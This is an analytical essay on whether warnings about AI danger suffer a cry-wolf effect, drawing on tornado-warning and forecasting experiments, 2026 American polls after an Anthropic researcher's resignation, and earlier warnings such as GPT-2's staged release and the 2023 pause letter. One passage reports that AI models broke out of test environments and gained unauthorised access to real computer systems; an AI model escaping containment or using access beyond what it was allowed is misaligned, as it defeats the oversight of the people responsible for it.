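Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning and asked people what they had actually done. They finished each round within about a month and completed 804 interviews after 17 events. The correlations they published imply that about 16% of people did nothing, 47% looked for more information or protected their property, and 37% took shelter. The sample probably overstates how often the public responds, since only 11% of the households they tried gave an interview, and those who did were disproportionately women and people over 65. Even so, most respondents did something in response to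 tornado warnings, three in four of which are false alarms.

People were less likely to protect themselves where false alarms were more common. When a county's false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, residents' odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and their odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. Other factors mattered more, and having no children at home reduced the odds of acting by as much as a 44-point rise in the false alarm ratio. Trainor and colleagues thought they had found the first direct statistical evidence linking false alarms to people's behavior, but urged significant caution in interpreting it.

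The residents had little idea how often the warnings were wrong. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2, although in most areas more than half the warnings were false. Their ratings didn't predict whether they took action, but the actual share of false alarms did. Trainor and colleagues couldn't explain how a figure that people didn't know was affecting them. People may have absorbed it without being able to report it, or it may reflect some other difference between counties.

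A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no effect of this kind. It surveyed 4,162 people online in twelve southeastern states in the summer of 2016. On average, respondents thought that 39% of their tornado warnings were false alarms, but the true figure for their counties was about 87%. The true share of false alarms in a county was unrelated to the share people perceived. Neither the true share nor the number of warnings in the county predicted whether people said they had taken protective action.

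People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted on a warning. Each extra percentage point in the perceived false alarm rate was associated with a little under 1% higher odds of acting. This is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect, but acting on warnings may itself make false alarms seem more common, because people who took shelter unnecessarily have more reason to remember them than people who didn't.

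When Lim and colleagues asked people how false alarms affected them, 58% agreed they were more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, but 44% said they became more critical of warnings and 38% said they would second-guess them. The strongest feelings after a false alarm were relief and gratitude, and anger didn't increase. When people explained why they had done nothing during a past tornado, 33% said they thought the storm was no threat and 11% said they didn't believe the alert. Another 11% said nobody else was taking action, much like the students who stayed in the smoke-filled room in Latané and Darley's experiment.

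### Experiments with money and salt

Surveys can't settle whether false alarms cause people to ignore warnings, because people aren't randomly assigned to places with bad forecasts. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a laboratory experiment on the question by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, and some received advice that raised more false alarms. Trust and compliance fell moderately as false alarms increased, but small reductions in false alarms made no significant difference. Participants who also saw the probability of freezing lost less trust when the advice was wrong.

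Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) ran a larger experiment with 2,000 people in Britain, reported in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*. In each of ten rounds, representing seasons, participants had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the season brought extreme weather. They saw a forecast giving the probability of an extreme season, with a warning if it was 60% or higher, and then stated the most they would pay for full protection. The computer then set the price at random, so nobody gained by understating what protection was worth to them.

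The researchers gave each of three groups a different kind of forecast without telling them how accurate it was. In the first nine rounds, about 25% of warnings were false alarms in the accurate group and about 58% in a group whose forecasts exaggerated the risk. A third group's forecasts missed many extreme seasons. In the tenth round, everyone received an accurate forecast. Among people who got a warning, the accurate group offered 330 points on average, and the group used to false alarms offered slightly less, 305. The probability shown in the forecast affected offers much more than the history of false alarms did.

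Judging only by the record, participants should have discounted the warnings far more than they did. In the group with many false alarms, an extreme season had followed only about 42% of warnings, so protection was worth about 210 points on average, compared with about 375 in the accurate group. These values differ by 165 points, but the two groups' offers differed by only 25. Each participant had seen only a handful of warnings, so they should not have adjusted fully, but it is hard to say they learned to ignore alarms.

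The group whose forecasts had missed extreme seasons paid more when a warning did come, 349 points on average. Going through an extreme season without a warning made people take the next warning more seriously, even though it came from the same unreliable forecaster.

### Evacuations and long waits

Trainor and colleagues cite several studies, including one of hurricane evacuations by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, in which earlier false alarms didn't significantly affect whether people left, even though evacuating is a much bigger burden than going down to the basement. People who stay behind mention the expense of travel, dangerous roads and looting. Television also tracks a hurricane's path for days, so a family who evacuated unnecessarily can see that the storm turned, which may make the order seem sensible in hindsight.

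For dangers that take years to arrive, the evidence is thinner and points in different directions. According to Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth*, doctoral research in fire-prone parts of Australia found that people tired of warnings and paid them less attention. But their fatigue was highest at the start of the fire season and fell as the season went on, whereas it would have risen if it depended only on the number of unfulfilled warnings. In Los Angeles, the sociologist Ralph Turner studied residents who had heard predictions in 1976 of a great earthquake that did not come. He expected them to decide that the scientists hadn't known what they were doing, but they became less sceptical as they waited.

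### Why the studies disagree

| Study | False alarms | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | True local ratio | Deaths and injuries | More where the ratio was higher |
| Trainor and colleagues | True local ratio | What people said they did within the past month or so | Less action where it was higher |
| Trainor and colleagues | Ratio people perceived | The same | No link |
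| Lim and colleagues | True local ratio | What people said they did in a past tornado | No link |
| Lim and colleagues | Ratio people perceived | The same | Slightly more action |
| LeClerc and Joslyn | Set by the researchers | Salting decisions | Moderately less compliance |
| Hembach-Stunden and colleagues | Set by the researchers | Money offered for protection | Slightly less |

Studies disagree partly because some measured the true false alarm ratio and others measured the ratio people perceived. The two are almost unrelated, so little can be learned about one by studying the other. The true ratios can also be imprecise. The counties Lim and colleagues studied had about 13 warnings each over five years, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where no warning had come true. With so little difference between counties, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

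Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found in a large regional survey that people who thought the tornado warning system made many errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a warning. This is the cry-wolf effect, but the warning was hypothetical, and what people say they would do may differ from what they do when a tornado threatens.

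The word "false" also causes confusion. Officially, a tornado warning is a false alarm if the tornado touches down just outside the area or just after the warning expires, but many residents see it differently. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to describe a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning that turned out wrong, and 35% described one issued without good reason, in a few cases an outright lie. A warned family who see wrecked houses in the next county are unlikely to think the forecasters had no good reason to warn them. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) notes that people also mistake near misses for false alarms, and recommends being open about errors to keep their trust. The main evidence against that advice is Breznitz's experiment with cancelled shocks, but his participants couldn't check his explanation, whereas anyone can check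 that a storm turned out to sea.

In one old version of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", the boy sees a real wolf each time, but the villagers' noise scares it off before they can see it.

False alarms probably reduce people's response to later warnings, since the randomised experiments agree on this. The reduction is usually small, and three false alarms in every four warnings is far from enough to stop people responding.

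### What carries over to AI

The tornado studies suggest that people respond to a rough impression of a forecasting record because they rarely know the record itself. Residents who underestimate their county's false alarm ratio by almost fifty percentage points are unlikely to know what Good or Minsky forecast, or how few predicted dates for AGI have passed since 2000. Their impression of AI forecasts will depend heavily on whether they trust the speaker. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, people who trusted their local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer, regardless of the actual ratio.

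The effect of partial confirmation should also carry over to AI forecasts. Someone who heard in 2023 that AGI was three years away, and now sees a chatbot write working software, may decide that the forecast was early rather than false. The British experiment also gives a reason to expect more attention to AI warnings. People take warnings more seriously after missed alarms, provided they notice the misses, and most groups of forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress.

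Weather warnings also differ from claims about AGI in who issues them. One agency issues every US tornado warning, so residents have a single source to trust or distrust. Claims about AGI come from chief executives, academics, forecasting sites and campaigners, and nobody has the authority to confirm or cancel them. A listener can therefore discount Musk and still believe Legg, but can also trust everyone less because of what Musk said. None of the weather studies tested which of these people do, because their participants dealt with one forecaster at a time.

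Even in counties where every recent tornado warning had been false, people knew that tornadoes happen and can kill them. By contrast, no forecast of AGI's arrival has yet come true. People may ignore a danger like that even without false alarms. Breznitz (1986), in *Hope and the Denial of Stress in the Nuclear Age*, wrote of his frustration at how little people involved themselves with the threat of nuclear war, and repeated false reports of missile launches could not explain that. Indifference to AI warnings is therefore weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect unless one can show that people were more responsive before the forecasts failed.

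People who receive a tornado warning know to shelter immediately, which takes perhaps half an hour. People who hear that AGI is two years away have no agreed response. Changing careers or moving savings is expensive, and looking foolish may hurt as well. Lim and colleagues' respondents felt very little embarrassment about tornado false alarms. New Zealanders who took the early warnings about H5N1 bird flu seriously were ridiculed by people they knew when the threat proved smaller than predicted. If preparing for AGI is more like preparing for bird flu, a false alarm could do more damage than the tornado results imply.

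The largest difference is how long feedback takes. People in the British experiment learned how good their forecasts were within ten minutes, while an AGI forecast may take a decade to resolve, by which time the forecaster may have retired and the listener may have forgotten the forecast. The cry-wolf effect depends on living through false alarms, so slow feedback should weaken it and leave more room for second-hand scepticism. Slow feedback could also make a bad start hard to repair. In an earlier experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc, people who began with very inaccurate forecasts went on trusting them less after the forecasts improved.

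Health scares about new technology are a closer match on this point. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University reviewed 31 warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, about products such as DDT and the birth control pill, after decades of research had shown which were right. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he wanted to know whether a newspaper reader at the time could have found clues in the story to whether the warning was true. He examined each alarm's origin, its main sponsors' biases and its media coverage, and concluded that some features visible from the outset helped separate true warnings from false ones. Newspaper readers had to judge each warning on its own features because they had no reliable way to rate the people issuing it.

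Listeners can also mistake a probability for a promise. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a boy gives low probabilities, his neighbours think he was wrong each time no wolf comes, and nobody responds when one does. Showing the probability preserved trust in the salting experiment, which offers some hope that real people do better. But "a 10% chance of AGI by 2028" tends to reach the public as "AGI by 2028", as happened with Legg's forecast for 2018.

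False alarms can also discourage people from giving later warnings. In August 1983, Texas officials who had earlier ordered evacuations that proved unnecessary decided not to recommend one as Hurricane Alicia approached, because they feared being accused of getting it wrong again. The storm killed 21 people. AI researchers grew similarly cautious after the forecasts of the 1960s failed.

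## Whether the public and officials discount warnings about AI

The fourth premise of the cry-wolf argument is that people discount claims about AI. September 2026 was a good time to check this, because one warning spread very widely within days and several pollsters surveyed Americans about AI before the month ended.

### The September warning

Jacob Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text. On 8 September he resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic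 researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but he didn't call it fake. He thought researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon within a day. He put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, which means making sure that such an AI does what people want. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also backed Coxon.

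Coxon's post gave a date for the danger it warned of. AI is very unlikely to kill everyone by 2030 unless systems far more capable than today's exist by then, so a reader who fully believed him would also have to believe that such systems were near.

Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people took it as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. A few days later, Dario Amodei published an essay asking the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Musk and Altman endorsed it.

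Politicians also reacted quickly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed banning superintelligence, invited other senators to a briefing. By 12 September three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate were backing the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

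The response to Coxon's post suggests that people had not tired of such warnings. Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier safety-motivated departures or mass statements from leading AI companies since 2023. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, while Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. That drop looks like fatigue, but Coxon's post then passed 100 million views within days.

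Views are a crude measure of belief, since they only count how often X displayed a post. The posts also differed more than Lichtenberg suggests. He calls Leike's "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but in the line he quotes, Leike complains that OpenAI was neglecting safety for "shiny products", which is a much milder warning than saying that everyone might die.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is a change in public mood. When Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, data centres weren't yet a political issue. By September 2026, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought it wasn't good to build them rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills. Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, a process described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. If so, the reach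 of Coxon's post is not evidence that it was more credible than Sharma's.

PBS reported that over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. This new evidence gave people who had dismissed Sharma's warning in February a better reason to listen by September, so it is hard to tell how much of the response was due to the public mood and how much to the facts.

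### Believing the warning and trusting the people who give it

"Discounting" a warning can mean thinking the danger isn't real, distrusting whoever gives the warning, expecting AGI to be far away, or believing the warning but not acting on it. People can do any one of these without the others.

Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13 to 15 September. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. This included 17% who thought it almost certain that AI could do so, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one (*Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Only 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, 2026). Landymore's headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, overstates the result, since a person can think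 a risk moderate without being terrified.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 38% of Americans very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This 73% supports Coxon and Hubinger less than it seems to, because "future", "could" and "potentially" all soften the question. A person who put the risk at 1% over the next century could honestly answer "somewhat concerned". When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and only 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves, the option closer to what the Anthropic researchers feared.

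CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) similarly found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But they wanted to slow development rather than stop it, and were optimistic about what AI could do for science.

Only 24% of the same Quinnipiac respondents had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all. Since 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% distrusted the leaders, at least 47% must have distrusted the leaders and also been concerned about a danger that several of those leaders describe.

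This makes sense if distrust affects belief in promises and warnings differently. A customer who distrusts a car dealer will doubt the dealer's claim that a car is reliable, but will not feel safer when the dealer admits that the brakes sometimes fail. Company leaders who say their product could kill everyone but keep building it may also be losing trust because people believe the warnings. In the Politico poll, about half the respondents thought that AI leaders who gave such warnings meant them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

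The 26% is the most useful figure in these polls for the cry-wolf argument, because it is the share of people who dismiss the warnings for roughly the reason the argument gives. That is a substantial minority, and it may be larger in a quieter month. Pollsters were asking only days after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, when the warnings were most prominent.

### Whether concern fell after earlier warnings

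To show whether people are growing tired of warnings, pollsters have to ask the same question more than once. Comparing different pollsters' questions is risky, as polls on halting AI show. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of AI, found just under two-thirds of Americans in favour of an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. In September 2026 Politico's poll found 48% for a pause, about 16 points lower, but its question called AI "good enough" already and set the pause against the benefits of continuing. In the same month Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Wording alone can apparently change the result by more than 16 points.

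Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked adults several of the same questions in April 2025 and March 2026. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* compares voters' descriptions of their feelings about AI with those from 2023.

| Opinion | Pollster | First asked | Asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in education | Quinnipiac | 54% (April 2025) | 64% (March 2026) |
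| The government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
| Businesses aren't open enough about using AI | Quinnipiac | 73% (April 2025) | 76% (March 2026) |
| Afraid of AI, or thinks it dangerous | Fox News | 16% (2023) | 10% (more recently) |
| Cautious about AI, or distrustful of it | Fox News | 8% (2023) | 12% (more recently) |

The fall in fear in the Fox News polls is the best evidence here for a cry-wolf effect. Hinton and others gave their first prominent warnings in 2023, and nothing terrible followed. But far more people now use AI and are used to it, which could also explain the fall. A cry-wolf effect should also be strongest in older people, but Fox News found that voters of 65 and over were the clear exception to the fall, and mostly still felt afraid or concerned or simply disliked AI.

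Other measures moved the other way. According to Gallup (2026), attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. That was little changed since March, although Sharma's warning came before the March poll and Coxon's came between the two. Opinion on that question seems to depend on something other than warnings of extinction. About three-quarters of American voters already agreed in 2023 that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Quinnipiac's 73% is close to that, and although the questions differed, there is no sign in these figures that people had tired of the warnings after three years.

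### When people expect AGI

The cry-wolf argument was originally about predicted dates, and people can fear AI without believing a particular one. For example, a survey respondent who sees a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity may be thinking of the year 2100.

The March Quinnipiac poll, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), comes closest to addressing this question. A slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Anyone who had taken Musk's forecasts literally should have found it slower than expected, so most people can't have been relying on forecasts like his. They may never have heard them, or they may have discounted them, as the fourth premise predicts. Todd's comparison of forecasts also fits this, since the general public was among the groups that most underestimated AI progress.

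The public might still discount claims that AGI is near while accepting that AI is dangerous. These views are compatible, but holding both would be risky if AGI were close, because people would support precautions in general but see no hurry about them.

Polls about investment are harder to interpret. In February 2026 YouGov (2026) found that 54% of Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI, 22% the right amount and 4% too little. Some of the 54% may think the technology is overhyped and the money wasted. Others may want less investment because they expect the technology to work and are worried about its effects. In the same poll, 63% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. A pollster could separate the two groups by asking whether AI companies exaggerate what their products will soon be able to do.

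### Believing it and carrying on

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

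Only about 2% of voters both expected extinction from AI and put AI among their top two issues. Roughly a third of the 6% who ranked AI that highly therefore expected extinction, compared with 27% of all voters, so they seem only slightly more likely than other voters to expect it. Rounding makes the estimate rough, but it suggests that voters who rank AI highly mostly do so for other reasons, such as jobs.

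Asking people to choose only two issues from all of politics is a demanding test, and the poll came three months before Coxon's resignation. People express much more concern when they can rate each issue separately. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC research centre ran on 24 to 28 September. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted to make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. However, agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, and people who wanted to vote on the issue had no obvious way to do so. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

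Cry-wolf fatigue may be one reason people who expect a catastrophe do so little about it, but the polls are no better evidence for it than for simpler explanations. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. In his poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Campaigns against data centres also fit his view well, since many people who have done nothing about extinction might easily go to a meeting about their electricity bills. Lichtenberg cites a count showing that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026.

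### Officials, investors and researchers

Officials, investors and academic researchers each have their own reasons for believing a claim or ignoring it.

The officials who resisted the September warnings didn't publicly base their case on old forecasts. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump played down the fears but opposed a slowdown mainly because it would give China an advantage. That argument works only if AI is going to be powerful, so it hardly discounts the technology. Lighthill, by contrast, told a British funder in 1973 to compare past predictions with performance, and the funding fell. Officials seem more likely to bring up past predictions when deciding whether to pay for AI research than when deciding whether to restrict companies that can pay for their own. They may have doubts they don't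 mention, and Congress had held years of hearings on AI without passing a safety law.

Investors' behavior is a poor test of whether people believe warnings of extinction. If AI kills everyone, nobody benefits from having sold their shares in time, so an investor who agreed with Hubinger might pay the same price as one who dismissed his warnings. Anthropic's $2 trillion valuation suggests that investors expect large profits, but those could come from selling good programming tools for many years without AGI. The ruling that Musk's self-driving promises were puffery suggests that courts already expect investors to discount such claims.

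Of these audiences, academic researchers argue most openly from past failures, and Mitchell and Brooks both based their cases for caution on them. Even so, AI researchers as a group gave much earlier dates in the 2023 survey than the year before, so knowing the history hasn't stopped the field from responding to new evidence. The computer scientist Cal Newport remembers a false alarm and still listens to new warnings. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. He tells this story to show that Coxon's kind of claim wasn't new, but he was shocked when Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with it.

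### A direct test

Neither the weather studies nor these polls directly tested whether learning about failed AI forecasts makes people doubt new ones. A simple experiment could test this, but a poll couldn't, even with a better question, because people who know the history of AI differ from other people in many ways.

Researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups. Two groups would read a short, accurate history of failed forecasts, including Minsky's from 1967, Good's from 1962 and Musk's from 2024. The other two would read an equally long text on an unrelated subject, such as the history of the bicycle. One group from each pair would then read a current claim that AGI is two or three years away. Finally, all participants would read the same definition of AGI and estimate the chance that it will arrive within five years.

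Suppose the bicycle readers say 20% on average if they haven't seen the claim and 30% if they have. If the history readers say 12% and 14%, the claim raised their average by only two points instead of ten, and they are discounting it because of the record. If they say 12% and 22%, the history made them more doubtful about AGI but no less responsive to the claim, and the cry-wolf argument fails. Researchers who compared only the two groups that had read the claim would find that the history lowered belief either way, so they couldn't tell the two cases apart.

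Detecting a small effect takes a large sample. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a study would need about 1,100 people in each of four groups, or 4,500 altogether, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the two kinds of reader in how much the claim changes their answers.

Researchers could vary whether a chief executive or a professor makes the claim. Wariness of sales pitches should weaken the chief executive's claim more, while false alarms should weaken both, so the comparison would help separate the two effects. They could also give some participants a history that includes the forecasts that were too slow, such as the 2054 date for solving a famous mathematics problem. And they could offer everyone a small payment and let them give up part of it for a guide to preparing for AGI, to see whether a change in belief leads to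 action.

Participants read about seventy years of failures in five minutes, so the experiment might miss the slower loss of trust that comes from living through them. It might also exaggerate how much the record affects the public, most of whom don't know it. Before showing anyone the history, the researchers should therefore ask a separate sample of people which AI forecasts they remember and whether they think those came true.

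## Whether earlier warnings about AI danger were false alarms

In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, told a panel he was chairing that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". Casey Mock, an essayist whom Gary Marcus quotes approvingly, goes further, calling the forecasts of "doomers" (people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe) wrong "nearly without exception".

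Calling earlier warnings false alarms groups worried researchers with enthusiasts, whose dated promises anyone can check once the date passes. But someone who warns that people might misuse a machine, or asks companies to wait until they understand it, makes a claim that depends on what people do next. To tell whether such a warning failed, one has to read its wording, which critics seldom quote.

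### "Too dangerous to release"

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. On familiar topics about half its passages were reasonable, though it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

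OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release". OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. The Next Web reports that the company briefed selected journalists in advance and that many stories about an AI too dangerous to release appeared the same day. Mitchell calls this an "overwrought headline".

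OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers thought GPT-2's articles were credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped select the samples. In November, readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, so OpenAI judged that releasing the full model would add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

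OpenAI warned of a danger, delayed release for nine months and found the danger small. It gave no date for any harm and didn't say that harm was certain. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the replications had made the delay pointless, while others praised OpenAI for starting a discussion about what to publish. The worry about misuse was early but not foolish, since Marcus himself now lists cybercrime and misinformation among the immediate problems of language models.

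Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, is more critical of it. In *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), he recalls "wild-eyed technologists" making "some very confident claims". That description doesn't fit the hedged announcement well, but his more general criticism does. In a passage quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), Clark says that well-informed forecasts of AI risks will come true at some point, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. Willison notes that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

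### The pause that nobody took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in which it asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The six months was the length of the proposed pause, and anyone who treats the letter as a failed prophecy has probably mistaken it for a deadline. The institute raised the dangers as questions, such as "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", and said labs should develop powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable.

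Nine days later, the organisers answered the charge of hype in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They said they assumed AGI was possible and would come "sooner than many expected", and added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

No lab paused in response to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, and the stronger models that followed caused no catastrophe. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the organisers had failed to get a pause but had deepened public unease, and that the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, considered the letter a success, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, said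 "It hurts the cause," arguing that the signatories had lost credibility with AI developers, whose help they needed.

If the letter implied that the models built just after GPT-4 might be catastrophic, events have counted against it. Its main complaint was that labs were racing to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control, and the labs have since partly come to agree. In July 2026, 1,134 staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for ways to slow AI if necessary (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In September the four biggest labs endorsed slower development, all within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). They were reacting to much stronger systems than GPT-4, so this doesn't show that a pause was right in 2023.

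Jones complains that the industry has been calling "unimaginable risks" imminent for years, and links to a news report on a May 2023 statement. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* quotes the statement in full. In it, more than 350 researchers and executives said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They didn't give a date or call the risk imminent. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". This criticizes their motives, and could be fair even if the risk is real.

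### Rules for models that proved harmless

Some proposals are harder to defend. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, proposed strict rules for models whose training took between 10^23 and 10^26 arithmetic operations, because such models could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Developers would have had to accept outside audits and withdraw any model they couldn't prove "absolutely trustworthy". But Meta had already released Llama 2 that summer, and by one estimate its largest version had passed the lower limit. Anyone could download it, and no catastrophe followed.

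This warning was also conditional and gave no date. But setting a threshold means judging where danger might begin, and this one was much too low. A government that had adopted it would have spent effort on harmless models and lost some of its authority by doing so.

How much that matters depends partly on whether governments can undo a rule that proves too strict. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that regulating AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with regulating it too little, and that a society which stopped AI development would be unlikely to forget to restart it. Clark thinks governments rarely give power back, so they will keep at least whatever they receive today. He helped found a company that such rules would bind, but the worry is reasonable. If Grace is right, setting a few thresholds too low does little harm, but if Clark is right,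 it does considerable harm even before counting the lost credibility. Clark still stands by one recommendation from 2019, that governments should systematically monitor what AI systems can do, which would be useful however soon the dangers arrive.

### Forecasts of lost jobs

Jones also says the industry told us years ago that AI would take our jobs, and that it hasn't. He cites no particular forecast, but some forecasts gave dates. Hinton was wrong that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Schmidt was wrong that it would replace most programmers within a year. In May 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, a period that runs until 2030.

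Forecasts that AI will eliminate certain jobs by a certain date belong with the promises of enthusiasts, even when the speaker sounds worried, because an enthusiast could make the same claim in a happier tone. They are also the warnings that ordinary people can most easily check, since people know whether their colleagues still have jobs. A missed forecast about radiologists may therefore reduce trust in safety advocates more than a letter about extinction does, though nobody seems to have measured this.

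### Proposals and predictions

Defenders of the safety movement reply that critics mistake precautionary proposals for predictions. Someone can ask for rules at a certain level of capability without believing that disaster will follow if they aren't adopted, just as someone can support seat belt laws without expecting a crash on every journey. Around the end of 2024, one defender asked on Twitter for a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and decided that none of the replies qualified. This was a limited test, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them sympathisers, and the defender judged the replies. But the critics this defender was answering, including Roose, hadn't cited such a prediction either.

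Roose's observation is strong evidence against warnings that put the risk high, but only weak evidence against those that put it low. Suppose each new generation of models has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Five generations would then pass safely 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Someone who began by thinking this view and the view that there was no danger equally likely should, after five generations without a catastrophe, lower the probability of the first view from 50% to 44%. If the warning had been of a 50% chance each time, the same five safe generations should lower it from 50% to 3%.

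The calculation is also too generous to Roose because it treats every release as a fair test of the same danger. A model that wrote about underwater fires couldn't have threatened civilisation, so its harmless release is very little evidence about a system that can break into computers. Nobody would survive to see a warning of extinction come true, so the false alarm ratio for such warnings will always be 100% for any living audience.

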